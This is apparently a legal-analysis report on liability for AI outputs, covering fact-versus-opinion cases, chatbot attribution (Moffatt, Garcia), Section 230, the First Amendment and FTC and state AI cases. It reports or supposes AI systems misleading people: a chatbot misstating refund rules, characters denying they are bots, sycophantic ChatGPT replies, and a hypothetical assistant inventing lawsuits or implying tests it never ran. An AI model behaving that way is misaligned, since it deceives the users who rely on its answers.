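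In *ZL Technologies, Inc. v. Gartner, Inc.* (2009), a case in the Northern District of California, the technology research firm Gartner won partly because it had been open about how little it tested. Its "Magic Quadrant" chart sorts software vendors into four groups, and it repeatedly put ZL Technologies, which made email-archiving software, in the least desirable one, "Niche". ZL claimed that its product searched more than a thousand times faster than that of Symantec, a "Leader", and that the Department of Veterans Affairs had made a $16 million purchase based solely on the chart. The judge agreed that search speed can be tested, but Gartner had never denied that ZL's product was fast and had praised its performance. Gartner had marked the company down for things like marketing, and how much marketing should count is a matter of opinion.

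The Ninth Circuit agreed in *ZL Technologies, Inc. v. Gartner Group, Inc.* (2011), an unpublished decision that does not bind later courts. The judges noted that nothing in the reports suggested that Gartner had tested the products. Gartner attributed its views to conversations with customers and with references that the vendors had supplied. An AI assistant that begins an answer with "After comparing the leading products" does suggest testing, and whether it made any comparison is a question of fact.

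The same appeals court reached a different result in *Enigma Software Group v. Malwarebytes* (2023). Both companies sold security software, and Malwarebytes's program labelled Enigma's products "malicious" and a "threat" on customers' computers. The trial judge dismissed Enigma's false-advertising claim, ruling that the labels were opinion, but the Ninth Circuit revived it by two votes to one. The majority reasoned that whether a program is malware is largely a factual question, at least when a security company is answering it for its customers. On a virus scanner, "malicious" means that the program does something harmful, which an engineer can check. The decision let Enigma try to prove the labels false but did not find that they were.

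In 2019 the Federal Trade Commission charged Office Depot and its software supplier, Support.com, over a scan called PC Health Check. Before the scan, the program asked about four common problems, such as frequent crashes. The FTC alleged that ticking the box for any of them made the program report signs of malware, regardless of what the scan found, and that stores used the reports to sell repairs that could cost hundreds of dollars. The companies settled for $35 million. On the facts alleged, an opinion defence would have failed, because the program presented its report as the result of a test rather than a judgment, and the test had no effect on the report.

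### Ratings backed by private information

Credit ratings are predictions about whether a borrower will repay, and predictions are usually opinions. In two cases about structured investment vehicles, investors nevertheless overcame the defence that ratings are opinions. These vehicles were companies that sold short-term notes to investors and used the money to buy longer-term assets, many of them tied to American mortgages. Moody's and Standard & Poor's had given the notes top ratings. The vehicles collapsed in the financial crisis.

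In the first case, *Abu Dhabi Commercial Bank v. Morgan Stanley & Co. Incorporated* (2009), Judge Shira Scheindlin of the Southern District of New York let the investors' fraud claim against the rating agencies proceed and dismissed the other claims. InsureReinsure, an insurance-law site, gives three reasons why the fraud claim survived. The investors had adequately alleged that the agencies did not genuinely or reasonably believe their ratings. The agencies also had a financial stake, since their fees depended partly on the investment vehicle's value. Finally, the agencies could not claim the special First Amendment protection for speech of public concern, because the ratings went to a select group of investors in a private sale.

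Scheindlin later called ratings "fact-based opinions", according to SDNY Blog's *Judge Scheindlin allows fraud claims against ratings agencies to proceed*. On this view, a rating conveys that the agency has drawn a conclusion from analysing data. Bilzin Sumberg's *Credit rating agencies' opinions are not immune* (2012) describes a ruling under New York law that, like the Restatement, took an opinion from a speaker with superior knowledge to imply that there were facts supporting it.

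The second case shows more clearly what superior knowledge can mean. CalPERS, California's public pension fund, had put about $1.3 billion into three of these vehicles. In *California Public Employees' Retirement System v. Moody's Investors Service, Inc.* (2014), the California Court of Appeal let the fund's claim for negligent misrepresentation continue. The agencies could see what the vehicles owned, which was kept secret from investors. They had also helped design the vehicles they were rating, and often received their full fee only if the notes went on sale. That fee was about $300,000 to $1 million, compared with about $50,000 for rating an ordinary municipal bond of similar size.

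The agencies replied that a rating is only a prediction. The court answered that it also describes what the vehicle owned and how sound it was at the time, and noted that the agencies charged for continuing to monitor each rating. There was also evidence that the ratings lacked a reasonable basis. Ann Rutledge, a former Moody's analyst, explained that the agencies modeled a crisis in which the vehicles could no longer sell new notes, but assumed that the vehicles could then repay investors by selling their assets, which the same crisis would make hard to sell. Rutledge said the agencies had "no empirical or logical basis" for this assumption.

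The rater's expertise alone would probably not have been enough. Gartner advertised the "combined brainpower of 1,200 research analysts" and called its research objective, but still won. The judge accepted that "objective" could simply mean unprejudiced and that Gartner's professional readers would recognise its rankings as opinion. CalPERS was a professional reader too, but it had no access to the secret portfolios, so its expertise was little use.

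Neither credit-rating case produced a final judgment that a rating was false. Fortune's *Moody's pays $130 million to settle financial crisis case* (2016) reports that Moody's paid CalPERS that amount to settle. The *Abu Dhabi* defendants settled just before trial. Robbins Geller's *Plaintiffs Reach "Landmark" Settlement in Case Against Rating Agencies and Morgan Stanley*, an announcement by the investors' lawyers, quotes a Reuters report that investors in more than three dozen other cases had failed to get that far. So the opinion defence usually worked for rating agencies, even when their ratings turned out to be disastrously wrong.

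### Undisclosed payments

A company can misstate how it made a ranking even if the ranking itself is pure opinion. LendEDU, a website that compared student loans and other financial products, told readers that its rankings were objective and that payments did not affect them. The FTC alleged in 2020 that financial companies were buying their positions, and that most of the favourable reviews of LendEDU on another website came from its employees, their families and their friends. LendEDU settled for $350,000. To prove its claim about the rankings, the FTC would have had to show that payments changed the order, but not that any lender deserved a different rank.

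A federal judge in New York had been much more forgiving in 2018. Kevin Davis, a lawyer, alleged that Avvo gave better ratings to lawyers who paid it while presenting the ratings as objectively calculated. ABA Journal's *Avvo's lawyer ratings are protected by the First Amendment, judge rules* reported that Judge John Koeltl dismissed the case, *Davis v. Avvo, Inc.*, without deciding whether this was true. According to Tushnet (2018), Koeltl considered the profiles an information directory rather than advertising, and said the ratings were opinions that nobody could prove false. Davis also complained that Avvo hid bad reviews of paying lawyers. Koeltl replied that each review was an opinion, and that Avvo had warned readers that some reviews might not appear.

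Tushnet objects that, on this reasoning, a food company could discard the tasters who disliked its product and then announce that it had won a taste test. The objection is a good one, because whether Avvo adds points for payment is a matter of fact, even if whether a lawyer deserves an eight is a matter of opinion. *Davis* and LendEDU are hard to reconcile on this point. LendEDU settled, so no court considered in that case the First Amendment defence that succeeded for Avvo. Davis's claim was also weaker because it lacked facts showing that consumers had relied on the ratings.

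An Australian court examined the workings of a ranking more closely than any of these American courts did. Trivago advertised its website as a way to find the cheapest hotel rates. In 2020 the Federal Court of Australia found that the algorithm choosing the most prominent offer gave significant weight to how much each booking site would pay for a click. In about two-thirds of listings, a cheaper offer was available than the one shown most prominently. Trivago lost its appeal and was later ordered to pay a penalty of A$44.7 million. The ruling is weak evidence of how an American court would treat a chatbot's advice, because Australia has no equivalent of the First Amendment and "cheapest" is far easier to test than "best". But it shows that a court can use expert witnesses to establish how payment affected an algorithm's choices.

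Ordinary advertising revenue is much less of a problem. Zillow sold advertisements to estate agents, and the plaintiffs saw the Zestimate as a way to steer visitors to those agents. According to ABA Journal's *Judge tosses lawsuit claiming Zillow uses Zestimates to funnel website visitors*, the trial judge thought any such marketing purpose did not amount to the kind of confusion that Illinois law forbids. The Seventh Circuit added that nearly all websites and newspapers try to fund themselves through advertising. In *Browne*, Judge Lasnik similarly distinguished Avvo's free listings, which were not "trade or commerce" under the Washington statute, from a newspaper's chart of mortgage rates, which could be if lenders paid to appear in it.

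An assistant with advertisements beside its answers is therefore in roughly Zillow's position. One that recommends whichever seller pays a commission is closer to LendEDU, especially if its developer or deployer has called the recommendations independent. If neither the developer nor the deployer has said anything about payment, the FTC would have to argue that users expect an assistant's recommendations to be independent and that failing to disclose the commission misleads them.

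### Who relied on the output?

The cases also differ in who was complaining.

| Output | Who complained | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Google's PageRank (2003) | The ranked website | Opinion; dismissed |
| ARGUS's safety rating (2005) | The rated airline | Opinion; airline lost |
| Avvo's lawyer scores (2007) | Rated lawyers | Opinion; dismissed |
| Gartner's vendor chart (2009) | A rated vendor | Opinion; dismissed |
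| Avvo's allegedly paid-for ratings (2018) | A lawyer | Opinion; dismissed |
| Zillow's estimates (2019) | Owners of the houses | Opinion; dismissed |
| "Malicious" and "threat" (2023) | The labelled competitor | Factual; claim revived |
| Credit ratings, *Abu Dhabi* (2009) | Investors in the notes | Fraud claim allowed |
| Credit ratings, *CalPERS* (2014) | A pension fund that bought the notes | Negligence-based claim allowed |
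| PC Health Check (2019) | FTC, for customers | Settled |
| LendEDU's rankings (2020) | FTC, for readers | Settled |
| Trivago's top offers (2020) | Australia's consumer regulator | Company liable |

The people and firms that sued over how a formula had assessed them all lost, except Enigma. The claims that got further came from people who had relied on the output, or from a regulator acting for them. Legal reasoning partly explains this pattern. Lasnik observed that a client who hired a disbarred lawyer because of inaccurate information on Avvo would be the direct victim, and much better placed to sue than a lawyer guessing at lost clients. One of the Zillow claims failed partly because the plaintiffs were not buying houses.

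The pattern is weaker evidence than it looks, because regulators choose strong cases and the three American companies the FTC charged in these cases all settled. The failed credit-rating suits also show that plaintiffs who relied on a rating can still lose. None of these cases involved an ordinary consumer who lost money by acting on a bare score, like a homeowner who reads "I'd avoid them" and hires a more expensive roofer.

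### A product recommendation and the verdict on Pellworth

Suppose the homeowner asks an assistant which dehumidifier to buy for the attic, and it answers, "The Calder 30 is the best choice for most attics." (The Calder, like Pellworth, is fictional.) On its own, this answer is like Gartner's chart, since "best" depends on how much weight noise, price and power should get. If the assistant adds that the Calder removes 30 litres of water a day, anyone can check that by measuring the water. If it adds that the Calder came first in its own tests, it is claiming that those tests took place, and Gartner's defence no longer applies.

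The same recommendation carries more risk when it comes from a retailer's own assistant, because the retailer knows how many Calders customers have returned and the homeowner does not. If a third of them come back broken, the homeowner could use the reasoning in *CalPERS* to argue that a seller who has the return figures and praises the product implies that those figures are respectable. That would extend the case well beyond its facts, which involved huge investments and agencies that had helped to build what they rated. The argument would be stronger if the assistant had access to the return records. If the retailer had advertised impartial advice, a commission from Calder would be a separate problem, however good the dehumidifier was.

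Most of the precedents are discouraging for Pellworth on the bare "I'd avoid them." A court that protected Browne's 5.5 would probably protect that too. The four lawsuits are more like ARGUS's count of enforcement actions, except that they are wholly invented, and the homeowner sees no sentence explaining that they were minor. "They are dishonest" falls in between. *Enigma* would help Pellworth if the assistant came from a service that vets contractors for fraud, whose customers could take "dishonest" as a finding. The word has no such settled meaning coming from a general-purpose assistant.

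The homeowner's case would depend more on the basis for the assistant's answer. If a home-repair marketplace's assistant advised against Pellworth because a rival had paid to get the work, the LendEDU theory would apply even though nobody could prove the advice wrong. If the marketplace held a private file of complaints, the homeowner could fairly assume that the assistant had used it. If the answer was based on no file, payment or search results, the assistant would have much less in common with the rating agencies, and the homeowner would have to argue that the answer implied evidence that didn't exist.

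Avvo, Zillow and the others presented these scores and labels as their own, so the courts could focus on whether the output was fact or opinion. A developer whose model writes a new sentence for each user can also dispute whether the sentence is the company's statement.

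## Is the model's statement the developer's statement?

American law has no general rule for deciding when a generated sentence is a company's statement. A plaintiff or regulator who wants to hold a company responsible for one has four main routes:

- The company *speaks through its product*, as it does through its website.
- It *adopts* an output by presenting it as its own view.
- The output is *part of a service it advertised*, so a bad answer can show that the advertising was false.
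- It *supplies others with the means to deceive*, and so shares liability for a statement somebody else makes.

Several companies could be involved in the false claim that Pellworth Roofing has faced four fraud suits. One company trained the model, and a home-repair marketplace may have deployed it in an assistant. A rival roofer might, as a business customer, ask the assistant to write a comparison page and publish whatever it produces.

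### Air Canada's chatbot

After Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. According to the chatbot's reply, customers could claim the reduced fare after travelling, within 90 days of the ticket's issue. A page linked from that reply gave the opposite rule. Moffatt flew, applied in time and got no refund, although an employee admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words".

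Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information given by its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), Christopher Rivers of British Columbia's small-claims tribunal took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". Rivers reasoned that a chatbot is just part of the company's website, and that customers have no reason to check one part of a site against another. Rivers found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to keep the chatbot accurate, and ordered it to pay C$812.02, including interest and fees.

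The decision in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* treated the airline as speaking through a product, and the result is hard to disagree with. But the legal academic Hedley (2024), in a message to colleagues titled *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, called it a low-level decision with a rather superficial analysis. Air Canada told the tribunal nothing about how its chatbot worked, and because the conversation took place before ChatGPT's release, the chatbot may not have used a language model. The airline was also the deployer, answering a question about its own fares, and nobody asked whether the company that built the chatbot had made the statement too.

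Rivers's reasoning would easily apply to a marketplace whose assistant misstates the marketplace's own refund policy. It should also cover the assistant's statement about the four lawsuits, which appears on the marketplace's site even though it concerns somebody else. The argument is, if anything, simpler when a developer offers a general-purpose assistant directly to the public, because the assistant is the whole product. The developer's best reply is that people expect an airline to know its fares but don't expect an AI company to know about local roofers. That is a reason to doubt whether the homeowner could reasonably rely on the answer, but little reason to think that someone other than the developer gave it.

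### Utah's statute

Utah has legislated a similar idea, first in the Utah Code (2024) and then in the Utah Legislature's *S.B. 226* (2025). The current version is the Utah Code's *Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which the legislature amended in 2026. Under it, a company accused of breaking a law that the state's Division of Consumer Protection enforces cannot defend itself by arguing that generative AI "made the violative statement".

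The provision removes an excuse but doesn't identify who is responsible, so the Division would still have to show that the developer, and not only the marketplace, had violated one of those laws. Pellworth could not use the provision in an ordinary defamation suit, because it applies only to the statutes the Division enforces. The same chapter contains a safe harbour for companies whose systems identify themselves as AI throughout a conversation, but it protects them only from claims that they failed to disclose the use of AI, not from claims that their chatbot deceived people about roofers.

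The Ninth Circuit took a similar view in August 2026 under the federal hacking law. Techdirt reports that the court considered a person, not an AI agent, to be the one "accessing" a computer, and adds that the hard part is working out which person.

### Rytr and the means to deceive

The FTC has taken both sides on whether a company is liable for supplying a tool that writes deceptive text. Rytr sold a writing assistant with more than 40 functions, one of which drafted customer reviews from a few keywords. In September 2024 the FTC alleged that these reviews contained specific details unrelated to the user's input, and that some subscribers had produced hundreds of reviews, in some cases tens of thousands. Rytr settled by agreeing to stop offering the function.

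The deception charge rested on a doctrine called means and instrumentalities, which goes back to a 1922 Supreme Court case about a clothing company that falsely labelled its goods as wool. The retailers knew the truth but their customers did not, and the Court held that the company had done wrong by giving retailers the means to commit fraud. The complaint also included an unfairness charge, on the theory that Rytr's service was likely to flood the market with false reviews and had little or no legitimate use.

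*Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* (2024) objects that the Commission had not accused Rytr of making any statement and had not found any published review written with Rytr. Ferguson argued that the majority's theory would also make the makers of pencils and word processors liable. In his view, a supplier of a product with both honest and dishonest uses should be liable only if it knows, or has reason to know, that a particular customer will use the product to deceive.

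By December 2025 Ferguson was chairman, and the Commission cancelled the settlement. The FTC's *Order Reopening and Setting Aside Order* lists three situations in which the doctrine can apply: when a supplier gives sellers deceptive marketing material, provides something inherently deceptive, or knows or has reason to know that a customer will break the law. The Commission found that the complaint fitted none of them. It also rejected the unfairness charge, because the complaint had not shown a likely injury to consumers or weighed the tool's benefits. Finally, it cited the AI Action Plan, in which the White House had told the agency to reconsider orders that unduly burden AI innovation.

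The legal reasons would be enough without the Action Plan. The original majority was right, though, that a tool that makes up details about a product will produce false reviews unless somebody corrects them. Ferguson answered that honest customers can edit a first draft. That is plausible for someone reviewing a single product, but much less so for an account generating tens of thousands of reviews. Still, the complaint never connected those accounts to published reviews or to anything Rytr knew about them.

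Both the complaint and its reversal treat the person who posts the review as the one making the statement. That reasoning fits a drafting tool, but it offers little protection to a company whose assistant answers consumers directly. The homeowner asking about Pellworth won't publish the answer and is the person it may mislead.

The doctrine best fits a developer that knows what a deployer is doing. Ferguson describes an older case in which a clockmaker let another firm use its famous trademark, knew that the firm was using it to deceive buyers, and did nothing. A developer would be in a similar position if it kept supplying its model after learning that the marketplace had instructed the model to invent complaints about unlisted roofers.

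### Advertised services and adopted answers

DoNotPay's legal documents are the simplest example of output that forms part of an advertised service. *Concurring Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* (Ferguson, 2024) quotes the company's promise to "Generate Perfectly Valid Legal Documents in No Time". If the documents are defective, that promise is false, whether or not DoNotPay asserted each sentence in them.

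The US District Court for the Middle District of Florida went further in *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025). Megan Garcia sued the chatbot company Character Technologies after her 14-year-old son, who had become attached to one of its role-playing characters, died by suicide. She argued, among other things, that the company had broken Florida's deceptive-practices statute because many characters insisted they were real people and some carried labels such as "Psychologist". Judge Anne Conway let this claim proceed. She counted the characters' denials that they were chatbots as part of the company's alleged deceptive conduct, without first asking whether a character's words were the company's.

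Goldman, in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, objects that what a character says is editorial content, not marketing, which is a reasonable objection to calling these lines advertisements. But however the law classifies the dialogue, a company that designs a product to deny being a machine has at least made a choice about what its customers will believe.

The case also shows how a developer might be liable for technology it supplies to someone else. Garcia alleged that Google had helped build the underlying model and integrate it into the app, and Conway allowed product-liability claims against Google to continue. Goldman fears that any company supplying a model to others could become strictly liable for the results. The order is narrower, because Conway explained that using technology Google had merely made public would not have been enough. Product liability concerns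 defects in a product, so it could apply without anyone deciding that Google had made a statement.

The remaining route is adoption, which usually requires the company to do something with the answer. A marketplace that displays "I'd avoid them" under the heading "Our verdict" has probably adopted it, as has a rival roofer that publishes the text. A German court went further and held xAI responsible for a false claim by its chatbot Grok about the campaign group Campact, reasoning that xAI had made the claim its own.

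| Route | Developer | Deployer | Business customer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speaks through its product | Strong if it runs the assistant; weak if it only supplies the model | Strong, as in *Moffatt* | Weak, since the answer is addressed to the customer |
| Adopts the output | Possible if it repeats or endorses an answer | Strong if it presents the answer as its own verdict | Strong once it publishes the text |
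| Advertised the service | Strong for its promises about the model | Strong for its promises about the assistant | Only if it sells the work on with promises of its own |
| Supplies the means to deceive | Possible if it knows or should know of a deployer's deception | Possible if it knows or should know how its users will deceive others | Possible if it gives false copy to retailers |

### Does Section 230 cover generated text?

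Even if one of these routes succeeds, a federal immunity might block the claim. Section 230, passed in 1996, bars courts from treating an online service as the publisher or speaker of information from "another information content provider" (quoted in Reason). If a customer posts a lie about Pellworth on a review site, Pellworth can sue the customer but generally not the site. But the statute defines a content provider as anyone responsible, even in part, for creating or developing the information. Courts often ask whether the service materially contributed to what made the content unlawful.

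The argument for immunity is that a model recombines other people's writing in response to a user's request, so the company only operates a tool. The data-privacy lawyer Collin Walke told Fortune (2025) that courts would probably extend Section 230 as far as they could, and that some had protected companies whose algorithms were "content neutral". A policy argument is that denying immunity will slow the growth of internet-based AI by adding legal risk. *Generative AI Will Break the Internet*, an article in a Harvard law journal, warns of this effect and predicts that courts will refuse immunity to systems that materially contribute to content.

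Baughman (2026), in *Defamation by chatbot*, argues that information can't have come from a third party if it didn't exist before the chatbot produced it. She cites law professor Eugene Volokh, who points out that people also speak by rearranging words they have come across and can still be liable for defamation. Brown reports in *Does Section 230 Protect AI* that Chris Cox, who co-wrote Section 230 as a congressman, also thinks it doesn't protect chatbots. GZERO Media reports that Justice Neil Gorsuch said at a 2023 Supreme Court hearing that AI now generates poetry and polemics, which in his view goes beyond "picking, choosing, analyzing, or digesting content".

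The case against immunity is very strong for Pellworth's four imaginary lawsuits, since no customer or newspaper ever reported them. It is weak if the assistant quotes someone else's false review. Many answers fall between these. If a model produces "I'd avoid them" from twenty reviews, it has added a judgment to the customers' evidence. A court would have to decide whether that judgment contributed anything unlawful or only passed on what the reviewers had written.

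On 24 March 2026, Judge Richard Seeborg ruled differently in two cases about scam advertisements for Chinese penny stocks on Meta's platforms. Goldman (2026) compares the rulings in *Section 230 Doesn’t Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy*. In *Suddeth v. Meta*, people whose likenesses the scammers had used in fake endorsements complained that Meta's algorithms had spread the ads, and Seeborg held that Section 230 barred the claim. In *Bouck v. Meta*, investors alleged that Meta's AI tools had written some of the false text and made some of the images, and Seeborg refused to dismiss the case on Section 230 grounds. He wrote that the scammers had supplied the inspiration, but the language was "still the creation of Meta".

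The *Bouck* investors still lost in June. They had overcome Meta's immunity by arguing that it helped to create the ads. Seeborg reasoned that, if so, the suit was about false statements by Meta that had led people to buy securities, and a federal statute bars state-law class actions of that kind. Another judge followed the ruling in two similar cases in July. This obstacle is specific to securities and wouldn't affect a homeowner choosing a roofer.

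*Bouck* is somewhat hard to reconcile with the FTC's later view of Rytr. In both cases a customer supplied an idea and the company's system added false details, yet Seeborg called the text Meta's creation, while the Commission saw no allegation that Rytr itself had created deceptive marketing. The outcomes differ partly because the legal questions do. A company loses immunity for a statement if it helps create it, but Section 5 still requires a deceptive act by the company. Meta also delivered the ads to investors on its own platform, whereas Rytr returned its text to the customer.

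These are early-stage trial-court decisions, and they don't all agree. Crowell & Moring, a law firm, notes that a court in the same federal district held in 2024 that a platform doesn't lose Section 230 protection by using generative AI to moderate posts. Moderating posts is different from writing an answer, so the decisions conflict less than they appear to. Munger, Tolles & Olson's *Jonathan Blavin and Andrew Nguyen Author Article on Section 230* (2026) reports that courts seem increasingly reluctant to apply the immunity when a defendant first asks for dismissal.

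Congress could settle the matter. Senator Josh Hawley proposed a bill stating that AI companies have no immunity for what their systems generate, but Senator Ted Cruz blocked it, Fortune reports. Hawley has continued to argue for repealing Section 230 altogether.

### Is the output protected speech, and whose?

AI companies have difficulty combining Section 230 immunity with First Amendment protection, because they claim the immunity by arguing that the words came from somebody else and claim a speaker's constitutional rights by arguing that the words are their own.

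Character Technologies avoided this problem in *Garcia* by relying on its users' right to *receive* the output. Goldman points out that this lets a defendant avoid saying whether it publishes anything, which could be useful if someone later sues it for defamation. Conway agreed that the company could assert its users' rights, much as the Supreme Court once let a beer seller challenge a law on behalf of the young men the seller could not serve. But she was "not prepared to hold" that the output was speech "at this stage". Her test was whether the output expressed something, and the company had compared its characters to those in video games, which the First Amendment protects, without explaining how they were alike.

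She relied on Justice Amy Coney Barrett's concurrence in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), a Supreme Court case about laws restricting how social-media companies moderate posts. Barrett reasoned that when a platform writes an algorithm to remove posts that support a particular position, the algorithm only carries out a human choice about expression. Barrett was less sure about an algorithm that shows people whatever it predicts they will like. She also asked whether any human makes an expressive choice when a platform's owners tell an AI tool to remove "hateful" posts and a language model decides what is hateful.

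Barrett raised the question without deciding it, but her distinction affects both the constitutional protection of evaluative statements and their attribution to the developer. A developer that deliberately trains its model to disapprove of unlicensed roofers has made something like an editorial choice, which strengthens its claim to protection but also makes it harder to deny that the disapproval is its own. If the developer never thought about roofers, and "I'd avoid them" emerged from thousands of unrelated preference ratings, both its claim to be the speaker and the case for attributing the opinion to it are weaker.

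Many commentators thought Conway was wrong. Goldman thinks that words strung together are obviously speech and that the open question is who the speaker is. FIRE, a free-speech group, argued in a brief that her decision broke with a long tradition of protecting new media, and AEI's *Is Chatbot Output Speech?* (2025) also criticised it. Barthold's *AI and the First Amendment* (2026) argues that the alternative to protecting AI output is letting the government decide which answers AI may give. Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbot Suits Open New Frontier in Debate Over Online Speech* gives a possible example, a law forbidding chatbots to recognise more than two genders.

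The critics have the better argument. If no one had First Amendment rights in a model's answers, a state could ban assistants from calling a president the worst on some issue, and that would restrict what citizens can read even if no human wrote the sentence. But protecting the output wouldn't make it lawful to invent four lawsuits, since newspapers are fully protected speakers and still pay damages for defamation. Protection would matter much more for "I'd avoid them", because it limits how far any law can punish a judgment that nobody can prove false. It would also affect the FTC's proposal on steering.

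No court has yet given a final, binding answer, and *Garcia* won't provide one because the parties settled in January 2026. Some other 2026 disputes raise related questions. Techdirt's *Federal Court Rules That Blocking Speech Is Protected By The First Amendment* (2026) criticizes a ruling by a federal court in San Jose that protected platforms' decisions to block speech but not their decisions to recommend it. If courts extended that distinction to chatbots, an assistant's refusal to discuss Pellworth would have more protection than its advice. In another federal case, the widow of a man killed in a shooting at Florida State University argues that OpenAI cannot use the First Amendment to shield its conduct, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*. Google must defend Robby Starbuck's suit over false AI-generated statements after losing its attempt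 to end the case in July, according to Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026).

### Is a paid answer commercial speech?

The government has more power over commercial speech, which at its core is speech that does no more than propose a transaction. Under the Supreme Court's test in *Central Hudson* (1980), misleading commercial speech gets no constitutional protection. To restrict commercial speech that is truthful and lawful, the government needs a substantial interest, and the restriction must directly advance that interest without going further than necessary.

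Charging for an answer does not make it commercial speech. People pay for novels and newspapers, which have full First Amendment protection. In *Bolger v. Youngs Drug Products* (1983), the Supreme Court classified a contraceptive maker's pamphlets as commercial based on a combination of three features: they were advertisements, they referred to specific products, and the company had an economic motive for mailing them.

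When a general-purpose assistant tells a subscriber "I'd avoid them", the answer has none of these features except perhaps the motive, and even that is remote, because the developer earns the same fee whichever roofer the homeowner hires. The answer looks more like a consumer magazine's advice than an advertisement. If a retailer's assistant recommended a dehumidifier that the retailer sells, a court could easily treat the recommendation as commercial even though a model chose the words, because it would concern a specific product and come from a company trying to sell it. An assistant whose developer takes a commission from one of Pellworth's rivals falls between these two cases, and the commission would probably be stronger evidence of a commercial motive than the subscription fee.

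A developer's own claims about its assistant are simpler. A claim such as "Checks court records before it answers" promotes a product, so it is commercial speech, and the First Amendment doesn't protect it if it is misleading. This gives regulators a good reason to prefer the advertised-service route, because they can challenge the promise, and use the answers as evidence, without asking a court to decide whether the answers are protected speech.

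### Liability without a human speaker

Several scholars have considered what the law should do when nobody at the company intended, or even saw, the harmful sentence. In *Where's the Liability in Harmful AI Speech?* (2023), Peter Henderson, Tatsunori Hashimoto and Mark Lemley examine defamation, speech that forms part of a crime, and wrongful death. They argue against blanket immunity for AI companies but find many obstacles to holding them liable. They say liability often depends on technical details of how a system works, so courts should consider which designs their rulings encourage. For example, if Section 230 protected quotations but not summaries, a developer would have a reason to make its assistant quote reviews of Pellworth rather than summarize them, even when a summary would help the homeowner more.

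In *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (2024), Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin note that much law depends on what a person knew or meant. Current AI systems don't have intentions as people do, so a strict reading of those rules could exempt their output. Ayres and Balkin would treat an AI program as an agent acting for people, and hold the people and companies behind it to objective standards, such as reasonable care in reducing risk. They think the actual-malice rule in defamation exists to keep people from being frightened into silence, which isn't a danger for a program.

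There is a practical objection to that last point. Although a program can't be frightened, lawsuits might frighten its developer into training the model to avoid criticising anyone. Homeowners would then lose accurate warnings along with the false ones. The proposal would also change defamation law far more than consumer-protection law, since Section 5 already applies regardless of intent.

Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell go further in *Do Large Language Models Have a Legal Duty to Tell the Truth?* (2024), proposing a broad truth-related duty for companies that provide language models. They find that European law imposes such duties only in limited areas. Their proposal addresses what they call careless speech, meaning confident, plausible answers with small errors, omissions or biases that gradually degrade shared knowledge. Deception law tends to miss this harm because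 a small error may not affect any one person's purchase. In the United States, however, a general duty of truthfulness would face serious First Amendment objections, particularly outside advertising.

It would also be difficult to apply to judgments such as "I'd avoid them". A court could at most ask whether the system had consulted any relevant evidence and whether the answer gave a fair impression of how much evidence there was.

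## What have the FTC and the states charged in AI cases so far?

The FTC and the states have mostly accused AI companies of making false promises about their products. One item in the Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) against OpenAI comes closest to an exception, because it treats the way ChatGPT talks about itself as a false claim by the company. Florida also describes a great deal of bad advice and flattery from ChatGPT, but it uses those answers as evidence that OpenAI's marketing was false and its product dangerous, and doesn't list any of them as false statements in themselves.

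The table covers the main cases up to November 2026. In the third column, a claim counts as evaluative if it is a judgment, such as "safe", rather than something anyone could check, such as a percentage.

| Representation challenged | About the model or by it? | Evaluative? | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| DoNotPay's "robot lawyer" could replace a human one (FTC, 2024) | About | Partly | Settled for $193,000 |
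| Details in reviews from Rytr's writing tool (FTC, 2024) | By, for customers to post | Partly | Settled; the FTC cancelled the order in 2025 |
| Pieces Technologies' rate of severe errors was below 1 in 100,000 (Texas, 2024) | About | No, but "severe" involves judgment | Settled without a penalty |
| Evolv's scanners detected weapons and ignored harmless items (FTC, 2024) | About | No | Settled |
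| IntelliVision's software had "zero gender or racial bias" (FTC, 2024) | About | Partly | Settled |
| Workado's detector was 98 percent accurate (FTC, 2025) | About | No | Settled |
| "Sycophantic and delusional" chatbot outputs (42 attorneys general, 2025) | By | Often | Letter only |
| ChatGPT is safe, capable and properly tested (Florida, June 2026) | About | Partly | Pending |
| ChatGPT has human characteristics (Florida, June 2026) | By | No | Pending |
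| ChatGPT is safe, "trustworthy and reliable" (eight states, October 2026) | Mainly about | Mostly | Pending |
| ChatGPT is safe (Texas, October 2026; California, November 2026) | Mainly about | Mostly | Pending |

### Promises the FTC could test

DoNotPay sold subscriptions to its "robot lawyer". The FTC alleged in 2024 that the company had never tested whether the service performed as well as a human lawyer, and had hired no lawyers to check its work. DoNotPay agreed to pay $193,000 and to warn past subscribers about the service's limits. A company that compares its software to a profession has made a claim it could test, even if how good a lawyer is seems a matter of opinion. It could, for instance, ask experienced lawyers to mark letters without knowing who wrote them. The FTC didn't have to find a customer whose letter was bad, because an advertiser needs evidence before it makes such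 a claim.

Evolv Technologies sold AI-assisted security scanners to schools and other places, and claimed that the scanners detected weapons while ignoring harmless belongings. The FTC alleged that they missed some weapons and set off alarms for laptops and water bottles. In October 2022, at a school that used the scanners, a student brought in a seven-inch knife and stabbed another student. The school then raised the scanners' sensitivity, and the false-alarm rate reached 50%. The settlement let some schools cancel their contracts.

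IntelliVision advertised facial-recognition software with "zero gender or racial bias" and said it had trained the software on millions of faces. The FTC alleged that the training images showed only about 100,000 people and that the company lacked evidence for its claim about bias. "Bias" has several competing definitions. Software could make as many mistakes about men as about women overall and still wrongly match women to strangers more often. Commissioner Andrew Ferguson argued in a concurring statement that a company that leaves the word undefined must have evidence for every reasonable meaning consumers might give it. Under puffery doctrine, by contrast, a vague enough claim usually needs no evidence. The word "zero" probably explains the difference, because it makes the claim sound like a measurement.

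Workado sold a tool for detecting AI-written text and advertised it as 98 percent accurate. The FTC alleged in 2025 that the tool was only 53 percent accurate on general text in independent testing, barely better than chance, because the underlying model's developers had built it for academic writing.

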